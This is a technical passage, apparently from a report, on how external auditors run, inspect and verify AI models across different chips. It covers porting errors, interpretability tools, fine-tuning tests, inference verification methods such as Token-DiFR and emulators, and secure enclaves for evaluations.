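An auditor who ported LoRA+ to four TPU chips without running it on a GPU would naturally blame the method for a fault in the port. The auditor would get 84.89% accuracy, while the paper reports that LoRA+ beats plain LoRA's 85.6%. With LM-Steer, the auditor could make the opposite mistake and blame the port, which scored 29.41 against a published 57.26. The original code scored only 27.95 on the GPU.

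A silent fault could also make a model look safer than it is. If an auditor fine-tunes a model to test for dangerous abilities and the ported code trains it badly, the model may fail to learn, and the auditor may wrongly report that the risk is low. Clipping doesn't matter for an auditor who only runs a finished model, but a faulty kernel or a bad number format can still lower the model's scores.

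The remedy is cheap for small projects. The full GPU reference runs for all ten projects cost about $23 in total, compared with about $108 for the agent. But an auditor of a frontier model may not be able to use the original chip, and wouldn't need a port if they could use it freely.

The saved outputs in Liang and colleagues' method suggest a way to solve this problem. The developer could run a few hundred of the auditor's prompts on its own chips and record the token probabilities and the activations from several layers. The auditor would run the same prompts through the port and start looking for the error at the first layer where the two sets of activations differed by more than rounding. If the audit includes fine-tuning, the developer should also record the loss and gradients from the first few hundred steps. The auditor should choose the prompts, so that the developer can't pick ones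 that hide a problem, and repeat the comparison whenever the number of chips changes.

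## Open-weight releases: Grok-1, Gemma, gpt-oss and DeepSeek

The ten ported projects were small, and their code was public. Some developers have also published the weights of much larger models. Anyone, including an outside auditor, can then run, change and inspect the model if they have suitable chips, working code and enough money. xAI released Grok-1 with slow JAX code. Programmers introduced errors when they translated Google's Gemma for other frameworks. OpenAI's gpt-oss uses a number format that few chips can calculate with directly, and DeepSeek has not disclosed all the chips it used for its V4 model.

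### Grok-1 needed eight GPUs

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published Grok-1 on 17 March 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. With 314 billion weights, it was the largest language model available to the public at the time. xAI had trained it with its own software, built on JAX and the programming language Rust, but did not disclose the chips.

Grok-1 is a mixture-of-experts model with eight experts in each layer, and each token passes through two of them. The next token may use different experts, so all eight have to stay in memory. Most weights take up one byte each. Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, gave the download size as 318 GB and estimated that the model would need 320 GB of GPU memory. Four 80 GB GPUs have that much in total, which would leave no room for the calculations themselves. Asif, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *xAI just released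 a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?*, put the requirement at eight Nvidia A100s with 80 GB each.

xAI kept the accompanying code simple. In the notes to its repository, *Grok-1*, it warned that its implementation of the experts "is not efficient" and explained that it had wanted to check the model's correctness without custom kernels. This made the code a good reference, since nothing in that layer depended on one make of chip. It also worked: the University of Kentucky's *Grok-1 Weights Released* includes a log of the code running on eight accelerators and producing fluent text.

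But the code was too slow for a full evaluation, so Asif and colleagues at the Vector Institute in Canada tested Grok-1 on only three of MMLU's 57 subjects, or 470 of its 14,042 questions. The model got 41% of the college mathematics questions right, compared with 46% for Mixtral 8x7B, a model less than a sixth of its size. That subject has only 100 questions, so chance alone could explain the gap.

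A Hugging Face user called keyfan had posted a PyTorch port of Grok-1 by 19 March, two days after the release. The company HPC-AI Tech uploaded the weights for another port on 20 March and added instructions on 22 March. The version history of its *grok-1* repository shows that the company's programmers corrected the attention code and the size of a layer before they added the weights.

The ports also changed the hardware requirements. The port by keyfan stored each weight in two bytes instead of one, so it took up 631 GB and only just fits on eight 80 GB GPUs. For lack of hardware, keyfan tested it in 8-bit form. HPC-AI Tech's *314 Billion Parameter Grok-1 Inference Accelerated by 3.8x* reports that the company's version ran on eight Nvidia H800s almost four times as fast as alternatives such as the JAX code. The standard engine vLLM now supports Grok-1, with a fast kernel for the experts.

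Because of JAX, an auditor in March 2024 had to either wait a few days or run a very slow evaluation. Others later solved both problems, but auditors still needed several large GPUs.

### Errors in translating Gemma

Google released the first Gemma models, in sizes it called 2B and 7B, in February 2024. It had trained them on TPUs with JAX, but outsiders didn't have to use either. *Introducing Gemma models in Keras* (Görner, 2024) presented a version for Keras, a high-level library, that let users switch between JAX, PyTorch and TensorFlow by changing one setting. At first, only the new tools for splitting the model across several chips required JAX. Hugging Face added a PyTorch version to its transformers library.

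These versions loaded the same weights but did slightly different calculations. *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (Han and Han, 2024) listed eight problems within two weeks of the release. Daniel and Michael Han, who run the fine-tuning software company Unsloth, had started looking because the training losses didn't match.

One error affected how the Keras version recorded word order. Gemma encodes each token's position by rotating pairs of numbers through angles that depend on the position. Google's original code stored positions as whole numbers, but the Keras version could convert them to bfloat16. Between 4,096 and 8,192, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 32 apart, so positions 8,190 and 8,191 both became 8,192. The last 16 positions in a text of 8,192 tokens would all have become identical. Positions up to 256 were still exact, so an auditor who tested only short prompts would have missed the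 error.

Hugging Face's version had a similar fault. Version 4.38.2 corrected it by always calculating the rotations in 32 bits, according to the company's *Releases*. The previous release, 4.38.1, had fixed a different error, in which the attention code assumed that two widths were equal. That error would have stopped the program, because the widths differ in the 7B model, but the rounded positions produced no error message.

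Gemma multiplies each token's initial numbers by the square root of the model's width. For the 7B model, this is √3072 ≈ 55.4256, but Google's JAX code rounds it to 55.5, the nearest bfloat16 number. A port that used the more accurate 55.4256 would therefore match the model Google trained less closely.

The same applies to GELU, a function that Gemma applies inside every layer. Google had trained the model with a fast approximation, but Hugging Face's version used the exact function. For an input of 1, the exact result is 0.84134 and the approximate one 0.84119. Both round to the same bfloat16 number, so this difference was probably much less harmful than the wrong positions. *Low Level Technicals of LLMs* (Han, 2024) used the case to argue that the right calculation is the one used in training, whatever its name. Hugging Face has since made the approximation its default for Gemma.

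Gemma 2, released in June 2024, had a more serious problem. Google had trained it to limit its attention scores, which determine how strongly each token draws on the others, by replacing each score s with

50 × tanh(s / 50).

A score of 5 hardly changes, but a score of 100 falls to about 48. Hugging Face mistakenly left this step out of the basic attention code in its port, and restored it in version 4.42.3 after noticing that the largest model, with 27 billion weights, needed it most.

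Programmers made all of these errors while rewriting the model for another framework, and none came from a chip. Outsiders could find them because Google had published its own JAX code for comparison. An auditor with Nvidia GPUs could also have avoided them by running that code directly, since JAX supports GPUs well.

### Reading and changing activations

An auditor who has the weights running correctly can look inside the model. In PyTorch, the basic tool is the hook, which can change a layer's output as well as record it. PyTorch then passes the changed output to the next layer. This lets an auditor test where a model keeps a piece of information:

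1. Run the prompt "The capital of France is" and save the output of layer 12 at the word "France".
2. Run "The capital of Italy is" and let a hook replace the output at "Italy" with the saved numbers.
3. Check the answer. If it changes from Rome to Paris, layer 12 carries the information about the country at that position.

TransformerLens, a PyTorch library, gives the same names to the same places in many models. For example, `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` refers to the numbers that enter block 8. An auditor can therefore write a test once and apply it to several models. But version 2 loads the weights into its own implementation of each model, which amounts to another port and can contain errors like Gemma's. By default, it also rearranges some weights in ways that preserve the model's answers but can change its activations.

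NNsight, another PyTorch library, works on the original model code. The user specifies which values to save or replace, and NNsight does so while the model runs. It can also send these instructions to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service that hosts large open-weight models on shared Nvidia GPUs. NDIF runs the model and returns only the values the user asked for, so auditors don't need a large GPU of their own to examine the models NDIF hosts.

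JAX usually compiles the whole model into one program, which an ordinary hook can't interrupt. *Penzai + Treescope* (Johnson, 2024) describes a JAX library that represents a model as a data structure made of small parts. To record an activation, the user inserts a part that saves it and then runs the modified model. Penzai's tutorial does this with Google's own JAX weights for Gemma 7B. Google DeepMind (2024) has also released *Mishax*, which inserts probes into a model's source code so that researchers don't have to maintain a separate copy.

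| Tool | Framework | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hooks | PyTorch | Nvidia and AMD GPUs; eager mode on TPUs and Trainium should also work |
| TransformerLens | PyTorch | Mostly Nvidia GPUs; also Apple chips and CPUs |
| NNsight | PyTorch | The user's own hardware, or NDIF's Nvidia GPUs |
| Penzai | JAX | TPUs, GPUs and CPUs |

PyTorch has far more tools than JAX, but coding agents may narrow the gap. *IRTK*, a JAX toolkit on PyPI, is modelled on TransformerLens and has more than 170 analysis modules. Its developer says that Anthropic's Opus wrote the first version and warns users that results may vary.

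### Gemma Scope

A single activation is hard to interpret, because most of its numbers take part in representing many different things. A sparse autoencoder tries to rewrite it as a short list of features, each with a recognisable meaning. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained a large collection of them for Gemma 2 and published the weights. For an activation x, each autoencoder calculates

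f = JumpReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec.

The first line turns the activation into a longer list of numbers, f, one for each feature. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, x has 2,304 numbers and f has between about 16,000 and a million. JumpReLU keeps a number if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The second line uses the surviving features to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

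‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero features),

where a larger λ leaves fewer features but a less accurate copy.

Google's researchers trained more than 400 autoencoders, or more than 2,000 counting versions with different values of λ. They used TPUs and over 20% as much compute as it took to train GPT-3. Storage was also a problem. For one place in one layer of the 9-billion-weight model, they saved the activations for eight billion tokens, each made up of 3,584 four-byte numbers, which took about 115 terabytes. The whole project took up around 20 pebibytes, almost 200 times as much.

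Few outside auditors could afford to train these autoencoders on any make of chip, but they don't need to. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) used the finished autoencoders with Gemma 2 in PyTorch on Nvidia's CUDA, together with TransformerLens and SAELens, a library for sparse autoencoders. The researchers therefore didn't need TPUs to study a model and an inspection tool that Google had built on them.

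Moving an autoencoder to another chip can still change its results, because numerical noise can switch a feature off. If a feature's threshold is 1.00, a value of 1.01 stays as it is, but a value of 0.99 becomes zero. An auditor should therefore look for features that are active across many examples and not rely on a weak signal in one. A faulty port could cause larger errors, because the autoencoder would receive activations unlike those it was trained on. Lieberum and colleagues also left out the token that marks the start of a text, so results at that position may mean little.

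*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the collection to the Gemma 3 models, which have from 270 million to 27 billion weights. It added transcoders, which approximate what part of a layer calculates instead of just reconstructing its activations, and tools that follow features across several layers. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* puts the storage at about 110 petabytes, roughly five times that of the first version. Outsiders can load the autoencoders through SAELens, using the instructions for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*.

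McDougall and colleagues include an audit task in their list of open problems, using autoencoders to check whether a model is planning to deceive or pursuing hidden goals. They also note that researchers still don't agree on how to measure an autoencoder's quality. Here the method's immaturity is a bigger obstacle than the choice of chip.

### gpt-oss and the 4-bit format

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI trained both models on Nvidia H100 GPUs with PyTorch and Triton kernels, so most auditors already knew the framework. But OpenAI used an unusual number format, MXFP4, for the weights of the experts.

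MXFP4 stores weights in groups of 32. Each weight gets four bits, and the group shares an eight-bit scaling factor, for an average of

(32 × 4 + 8) / 32 = 4.25 bits per weight.

The larger model has 116.83 billion weights. About 114.71 billion are in the layers that contain the experts, and the other 2.12 billion use 16 bits, or two bytes, each. This gives

114.71 billion × 4.25 / 8 ≈ 60.9 GB

2.12 billion × 2 ≈ 4.2 GB

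Total ≈ 65.2 GB, or 60.7 GiB.

OpenAI lists gpt-oss-120b at 60.8 GiB, so it fits on one 80 GB GPU with some room for its working data. At two bytes per weight, it would fill about 234 GB, and an auditor would need at least three such GPUs. Three would be tight, and engines that split every layer evenly would probably need four, because the model's 64 attention heads can't be divided equally among three.

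Some newer chips can multiply MXFP4 numbers directly, including Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, AMD's MI350 series and Amazon's Trainium3. The H100 can't, but it can still save memory by keeping the weights in four bits and expanding each small block to 16 bits just before using it. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of transformers* records that Hugging Face extended the library's MXFP4 support to Nvidia GPUs as old as the 2018 generation. On a CPU, the library expands all the weights by default.

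Expanding the weights from MXFP4 to bfloat16 doesn't change the model, because in practice bfloat16 can store every expanded weight exactly. Before scaling, an MXFP4 weight can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign, and the scaling factor is always a power of two. Activations may still differ between engines, since some also round them to eight bits to make full use of the newest chips.

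Fine-tuning is harder. The steps between MXFP4 numbers are so large that a typical training update would disappear: a weight of 1 can move only to 0.5 or 1.5 unless the scaling factor changes too. An auditor can instead expand the weights to 16 bits and train those. With the common Adam optimiser, each weight then needs two bytes for itself, two for its gradient and eight for Adam's running averages, so the full model needs

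116.83 billion × 12 ≈ 1,400 GB,

or at least 18 GPUs with 80 GB each, before counting activations.

LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, needs far fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. For Gemma 2B, Görner reported that it reduced the number of trainable weights from 2.5 billion to 1.3 million. With LoRA, the original weights of gpt-oss could stay in MXFP4 if the auditor has a kernel that can calculate gradients through them. A kernel that handles all the experts in a single step may also hinder inspection by hiding their separate outputs from a hook. The auditor can then use expanded weights and slower, more general code instead.

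OpenAI based part of its safety case for releasing gpt-oss on a fine-tuning test. It trained gpt-oss-120b for harmful biological and cyber tasks and found that the model did not reach OpenAI's "High" capability threshold in either area. It said that it used its "field-leading training stack" for this test, and it did not release the resulting models. An outsider can try to repeat the test with the public weights, but if the resulting model performs poorly, that may only be because OpenAI has better training software.

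### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model on Nvidia GPUs. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds et al., 2026) cites reports that DeepSeek trained V4 on a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips and adapted it to run well on Huawei's. Other reports say that DeepSeek serves the model on Huawei's Ascend 950. But Ríos and colleagues found no mention of training on Ascend in DeepSeek's model cards or technical reports.

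An auditor with the weights doesn't need an Ascend chip to run a DeepSeek model. Roig tested V3.1 on both Nvidia and AMD GPUs, and Google and Amazon have also adapted their software for DeepSeek models. Size is a greater problem. V3 has 671 billion weights, mostly stored in one byte each, so it needs about 671 GB of memory and doesn't fit on a server with eight 80 GB GPUs, which have 640 GB in total. An auditor needs GPUs with more memory, a second server or a compressed version of the model.

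The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. It appears to have run downloaded DeepSeek weights on its own servers instead of calling DeepSeek's API. With this setup, DeepSeek can't see the test questions or change the model during testing, and the auditor can keep the same version for later tests.

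Results from testing DeepSeek's downloaded weights on Nvidia GPUs apply to the weights, but not necessarily to DeepSeek's own service. If that service runs on Ascend chips, a faulty operator like the one Wen and colleagues found on an older Ascend could affect its users without appearing in those tests. The service may also add filters or hidden instructions. To check for both problems, an auditor could run the same questions through the downloaded weights and the API, and investigate any difference larger than noise would explain.

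Ríos and colleagues cite a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored from about 0% to 85% on GPQA Diamond, depending on which company's API served the model. They attribute the gap to how each provider ran the model, including its hardware. Ordinary differences between chips can't plausibly explain a score near zero on a multiple-choice test, where guessing gives about 25%. A wrong prompt format or answers cut off too early seem more likely causes.

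### Models with no hardware information

Ríos and colleagues, who published their study with Hugging Face, examined how often developers disclose their training chips for the 4,000 most downloaded models on the site in early May 2026. They used software to search each model's description, code repository and research paper for signs of particular chips, and a language model to judge unclear cases. They found no sign of the hardware for at least 40% of the models. They found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 of 3,876 models, or 41%. Zhipu AI was the only well-known developer whose own documents mentioned training on Ascend chips.

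The Nvidia figure may be too high. The software treated a mention of CUDA as strong evidence of Nvidia hardware, but many developers mention it only to show users how to run a model. Hugging Face's original example for Gemma sends the input to a device called `cuda`, although Google trained Gemma on TPUs.

Most audits can be done without the missing information, though its absence is inconvenient. Asif and colleagues, for example, could test Grok-1 without knowing where xAI had trained it. An auditor would need to know the training hardware to reproduce the training closely, or to investigate whether a fault arose there. Knowing which chip and engine produced a published score is more useful, because it helps an auditor explain why their own result differs. Ríos and colleagues want developers to disclose both the training and the serving hardware whenever they release a model.

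Developers of closed models disclose even less. Epoch AI's database of notable models lists training hardware for only 38% of the closed ones, and some of that information doesn't come from the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have each been publicly linked to Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, but neither says which it used to train each model.

Better disclosure would not let outsiders port closed models such as Claude and Gemini, because their weights have not been released. Even after renting every chip mentioned here, an auditor could not run these models, attach hooks to them or train an autoencoder on their activations. Grok-1's weights were released, and two outside groups ported the model from JAX within days.

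A developer could let outsiders inspect a closed model on its own servers, through a service like NDIF. For Gemini, the auditor's tools would have to work with JAX, but most published inspection tools are for PyTorch.

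## Checking a run on someone else's chips

An auditor who tests a closed model on the developer's servers needs evidence that the servers ran the right model with the right settings. Even an honest developer's word may not be enough, because the developer may not know about a fault. Anthropic, for example, took weeks to find faults on its own servers. The auditor can get better evidence through recomputation, which repeats part of the run elsewhere, or from a secure enclave, which produces a signed record of what it ran.

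### Why repeating a run isn't enough

Auditors usually can't verify a run by putting the same prompt through the same weights and checking for the same answer, because rounding differences can change the answer even on identical machines. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which Qwen3 235B gave 80 different answers to one prompt over 1,000 runs at temperature zero. A common reason is the batch size, which affects which kernel the engine uses and the order in which the kernel adds up products. In a mixture-of-experts model, the other requests in the batch can also affect which experts a token passes through.

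Rerunning the computation on a different chip adds further differences in the results. An auditor can either accept small differences and test whether they are larger than expected if the developer reported the run honestly, or learn enough about the developer's chips and software to predict the rounding exactly.

### Token-DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues took the tolerant approach in a method called Token-DiFR. It relies on how inference engines pick tokens. Most engines, including vLLM, add a random number to the model's score for each possible next token and choose the token with the highest total:

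total = score + temperature × random number.

Two computers with the same seed add the same random numbers, so only differences in the scores can lead them to choose different tokens. The check works as follows:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on a seed, and the developer's servers generate an answer.
2. The auditor feeds the prompt and the complete answer into a trusted copy of the model, which calculates the scores at every position in a single pass.
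3. At each position, the auditor adds the random numbers from the seed and finds the token with the highest total.
4. The auditor subtracts the total of the developer's token from the highest total. If the developer's token is the one with the highest total, the result is zero.
5. The auditor averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the average with that of honest runs.

A model can often process a finished answer three to five times as fast as it could generate it, because the chip can handle many tokens at once. Processing the developer's answer also prevents one mismatch from causing others, since the auditor's copy of the model always continues from the developer's tokens rather than its own.

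For example, suppose the temperature is 1 and the auditor's copy gives "cat" a score of 5.00, "dog" 4.80 and "fish" 3.00. The seed produces the random numbers 0.30, 0.49 and 0.10, so the totals are 5.30, 5.29 and 3.10. If the developer's answer contains "dog", the gap is 0.01, which could easily come from rounding. If it contains "fish", the gap is 2.20, far too large to come from rounding. Karvonen and colleagues cap very large gaps so that a few rare tokens don't dominate the average.

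Tests of the method used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 30B, with about a million tokens collected for each setup. The reference setup was vLLM on an Nvidia H200 with 16-bit numbers. Other correct setups used Nvidia A100s, split the model across four GPUs, or replaced vLLM with Hugging Face's transformers library. The faulty setups had 4-bit weights, an 8-bit cache of values from earlier tokens, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or the wrong seed.

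Karvonen and colleagues measured success by AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of faulty runs the test catches against the share of honest runs it wrongly flags. The full AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty run gets a worse score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers calculated the area for false-alarm rates of up to 1%, the range that matters most in practice.

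With 4-bit weights, the AUC exceeded 0.999 within 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text. The 8-bit cache changed the model less, and the test typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect it.

For the two smaller models, the test worked almost as well when the honest runs came from a mixture of A100s and H200s. Qwen3 30B, a mixture-of-experts model, was noisier. The test still detected the 4-bit weights and the 8-bit cache, but the average gap could not distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from honest noise, though it could when both sides used the same H200 setup. On this model, switching from vLLM to transformers changed the results about as much as the 8-bit cache did, so the researchers left transformers out of their main set of honest runs.

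An auditor can therefore catch a large change without owning the developer's kind of chip, but may need that chip to catch a small one. All these results come from Nvidia GPUs, so to check a TPU from a GPU, the auditor would first have to find out how much honest runs on the two chips differ. To avoid needing every kind of chip, Karvonen and colleagues suggest making a small deliberate change on one machine, such as using an 8-bit cache, and treating any deviation larger than the one it causes as a fault.

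They also developed Activation-DiFR, in which the developer sends a compressed fingerprint of the model's activations along with the answer. The auditor computes the same fingerprint and measures the distance between the two. The method detected 4-bit weights from two tokens and doesn't require a shared seed, but the developer has to change its software to record the fingerprints. It was also less efficient when the developer and auditor used different chips. To detect the 8-bit cache in Qwen3 30B with an AUC of 0.999, the developer had to send 0.28 bytes per token when both sides used H200s. When the developer used A100s and the auditor used H200s, it took 7.25 bytes per token, about 26 times as much.

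Activation-DiFR would have missed Anthropic's top-k fault, because the model had calculated its scores correctly and the error came afterwards. Token-DiFR would probably have caught it, because in many places a working copy would have given the missing token the highest total, far above that of the token the faulty run chose.

But both methods need the model's weights. An outsider can already use Token-DiFR to check a company that serves an open-weight model. This is easiest at temperature zero, where the check doesn't need the seed. The weights of Claude and Gemini aren't public, so only the developer, or someone it trusts with the weights, can run the reference copy.

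### Reproducing a GPU's rounding exactly

An auditor who could predict every rounding step would need no tolerance, and a difference in a single digit would show that the developer had run something other than what it claimed. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that does this for matrix multiplication, reproducing the results of Nvidia's tensor cores on an ordinary processor.

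Nvidia documents the tensor cores' arithmetic only in part, so the researchers worked out the rest by feeding the chips chosen numbers. To measure the precision, they had a chip add 1, −1 and a tiny number. The right answer is the tiny number, but a chip that keeps too few digits loses it when lining it up with the 1. They made the number smaller until the chip returned zero. Ampere-generation chips, such as the A100, turned out to keep 24 binary digits while adding, and Hopper-generation chips, such as the H100, keep 25. Both cut off any further digits instead of rounding them.

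The two generations also group the products differently. Ampere adds the first eight products to the running total and then adds the next eight, while Hopper adds all 16 at once. Suppose the running total is zero, the first product is 2³⁰ (about a billion), the second is −2³⁰, the ninth is 1 and the rest are zero. On Ampere, the two large numbers cancel before the chip adds the 1, so the answer is 1. Hopper lines up the 1 with 2³⁰, which pushes the 1 past the last digit the chip keeps, so the answer is 0.

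Hawkeye matched the real chips' results in all 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices. It covers the Ampere, Hopper and Lovelace generations and three number formats. An auditor only needs to know which GPU the developer used. But Hawkeye does not yet handle attention or complete models, where the result also depends on how the software divides up large matrices.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) also deals with these software choices. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, first ran several open models repeatedly on rented Nvidia GPUs, using unmodified vLLM and transformers. Almost all of the models gave bit-identical results when the GPU type, software, number format, batch size and division of the model across chips stayed the same. Two A100s in different companies' data centres gave exactly the same results.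 The number of other requests in the batch could change the result, but their content never did.

The exceptions were certain kernels for models with integer weights. These kernels let parallel threads add to the same total in whatever order they finish, and one of them made Kimi K2 Thinking give varying results. Updating the CUDA software from version 11.8 to 12.1 also changed a model's activations by 1% to 5%, though updating from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing.

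Cankaya then wrote an emulator that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts the GPU's results. It includes a four-gigabyte table of how Nvidia's chips approximate one exponential function for every possible 32-bit input. Cankaya used an Nvidia interface to list which kernel cuBLAS, Nvidia's closed library, chooses for each matrix shape. In tests with Qwen3 4B, the emulator reproduced every value it checked, including 71 million in one attention block. It does not cover mixture-of-experts models, although Cankaya found that Qwen3's version requires no new kinds of arithmetic. It also does not cover some closed kernels that Hopper GPUs occasionally use for texts of fewer than 250 tokens.

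| What the auditor has to know | Token-DiFR | Hawkeye | Cankaya's emulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | All | Only the matrices in the multiplication | All, in the number format the developer used |
| Chip | Not essential, but a matching chip makes the test more sensitive | Type of GPU | Exact type of GPU |
| Kernels and software | How the engine picks tokens, and the seed | Nothing for the multiplications tested | Version of every library, and any custom kernels |
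| Batch size | No | No | Yes, at every step |
| How the model is split across chips | No | No | Yes |
| Chips tested | Nvidia A100 and H200 | Nvidia Ampere, Hopper and Lovelace | Nvidia A100, L40, L40S and H100 |

Most of the information in the last column stays the same from one request to the next. Only the batch size changes, and recording it takes one number per step. A developer could avoid recording it by using kernels that give the same result for every batch size. An earlier set of such kernels reduced a server's speed by about 20%, but DeepSeek reports little loss of speed with the ones it wrote for V4. A developer might be less willing to disclose its custom kernels, which can be valuable trade secrets.

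Emulation is slow, but an auditor needs to check only a random sample. If a developer misreports one run in 1,000, the chance of finding at least one among 3,200 is

1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96%.

For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, Cankaya estimates that the basic arithmetic for checking 3,200 exchanges a day, averaging 6,000 tokens each, would take about three high-end processors. Emulating the GPU's order of addition would take at least ten times as many. A professional auditor could easily afford thirty or more processors.

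Neither Hawkeye nor the emulator covers TPUs, Trainium or Ascend. Other researchers have similarly mapped the matrix circuits of AMD's MI200 and MI300 chips, and Cankaya expects that an emulator for those could be built. The same kind of tests should work on any chip a researcher can rent and program at a low enough level. On a TPU, however, XLA's closed backend sets much of the order of addition, so an emulator would also have to reproduce that ordering. Chip makers could save auditors much of this work by publishing the order, precision and rounding of their matrix circuits. Until emulators for these chips exist, Token-DiFR looks more practical because it treats their rounding as noise to measure.

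### How an enclave shows what it ran

A secure enclave lets an auditor check a run without having the weights. The chip maker builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise the chip's digital signature. As the enclave starts, it calculates a hash of each layer of its software, which is a short string of characters that changes if even one bit of that layer changes. The chip signs the hashes in a report called an attestation.

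*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an auditor checks an attestation. The auditor confirms that the signature leads back to the chip maker, and that the report includes a number the auditor has just chosen, so nobody can reuse an old report. The auditor then compares the report's hashes with those of the software both sides agreed on, which the auditor, or someone the auditor trusts, builds from its public source code. If everything matches, the auditor sends the test questions encrypted with a key that the enclave created when it started. The chip also encrypts the enclave's memory, so the cloud company that owns the machine can't read it.

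A GPU normally works alongside a CPU, so both chips have to provide an attestation. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a chat system that checks an AMD CPU and an Nvidia H100 before it sends any messages.

The enclave can also keep the developer's weights secret from the auditor and the auditor's test questions secret from the developer. Otherwise the questions could end up in the next model's training data, even by accident, and make its scores meaningless. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call this mutual privacy in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*.

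Each side could read the other's code to confirm that it doesn't copy anything out of the enclave, but the code may contain secrets too. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, as long as those parts use only functions from an approved list. Adding two arrays in PyTorch is harmless, for example, because the function cannot send data over a network. The enclave enforces the list, so neither side has to see the other's hidden lines.

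### Three tests of enclaves

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the partners used public stand-ins for their confidential material. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, replaced Claude, and five rows from a biology dataset replaced the institute's test questions. The enclave consisted of an Nvidia H100 and an AMD CPU on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

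The process took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and the partners spent the rest preparing and approving the code. The pilot therefore tested the procedure more than the hardware. Its organisers, citing earlier work, put the slowdown from a GPU enclave at less than 5%, while *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites about 20% for the H100. Either slowdown would be acceptable for most audits.

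Tests with real secrets came two years later. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outside organisations had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unpublished questions from MLCommons, a group that maintains benchmarks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content. Both tests ran on Google's cloud in an enclave with an Nvidia H100.

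Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, but the auditors tested this one on the H100, a different make of chip. Google supplied a version that ran on it, so the auditors didn't have to port the model themselves. The attestation covers only what ran inside the enclave. If Google serves the model to the public on TPUs, a fault in the TPU software like those at Anthropic would not have appeared in these tests.

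*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to extend the check to the public service. After an audit, the enclave publishes a signed record that links the model's hash to the test and the score. When people later use the model, it runs in another enclave, which confirms that the hash is the same and attaches proof to each answer, so users can be sure the answer came from the audited model. To provide this proof, the developer would have to serve those users from chips that support enclaves.

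They built a prototype with Llama 3.1 8B on Nitro, Amazon's enclave technology. Nitro enclaves use CPUs and have limited memory, so they stored each of the model's weights in four bits. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared it with the same model running outside an enclave.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
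| Enclave, four CPU cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, four CPU cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, eight CPU cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, Nvidia L40S GPU, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine, part of which has to stay free for the host system. The main problem was the CPU. The model took 15 hours to process 100,000 tokens in the enclave, compared with eight minutes on the GPU. In Schnabl and colleagues' results, using the enclave costs about 48 times as much as using a GPU. The figure they give for their method, 21.7 times, is the ratio for the CPU without an enclave.

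A GPU enclave would avoid most of this overhead and could hold the 16-bit weights, but it would still limit model size. Frontier models need many GPUs, and Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that enclaves on chips like the H100 couldn't extend across several.

All three tests were essentially black-box audits. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) proposes auditing a model's internals through an interface inside the enclave that would release selected measurements but never the weights.

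### Enclaves on Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs

An auditor can rent an Nvidia GPU with an enclave from several cloud providers. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced that H100s were generally available in Confidential Space, Google Cloud's service for parties that want to combine data without showing it to one another. Google also began previewing enclaves with a newer Nvidia chip, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell. Customers can have Intel check the environment's attestation instead of relying on Google. The announcement doesn't mention enclaves on TPUs.

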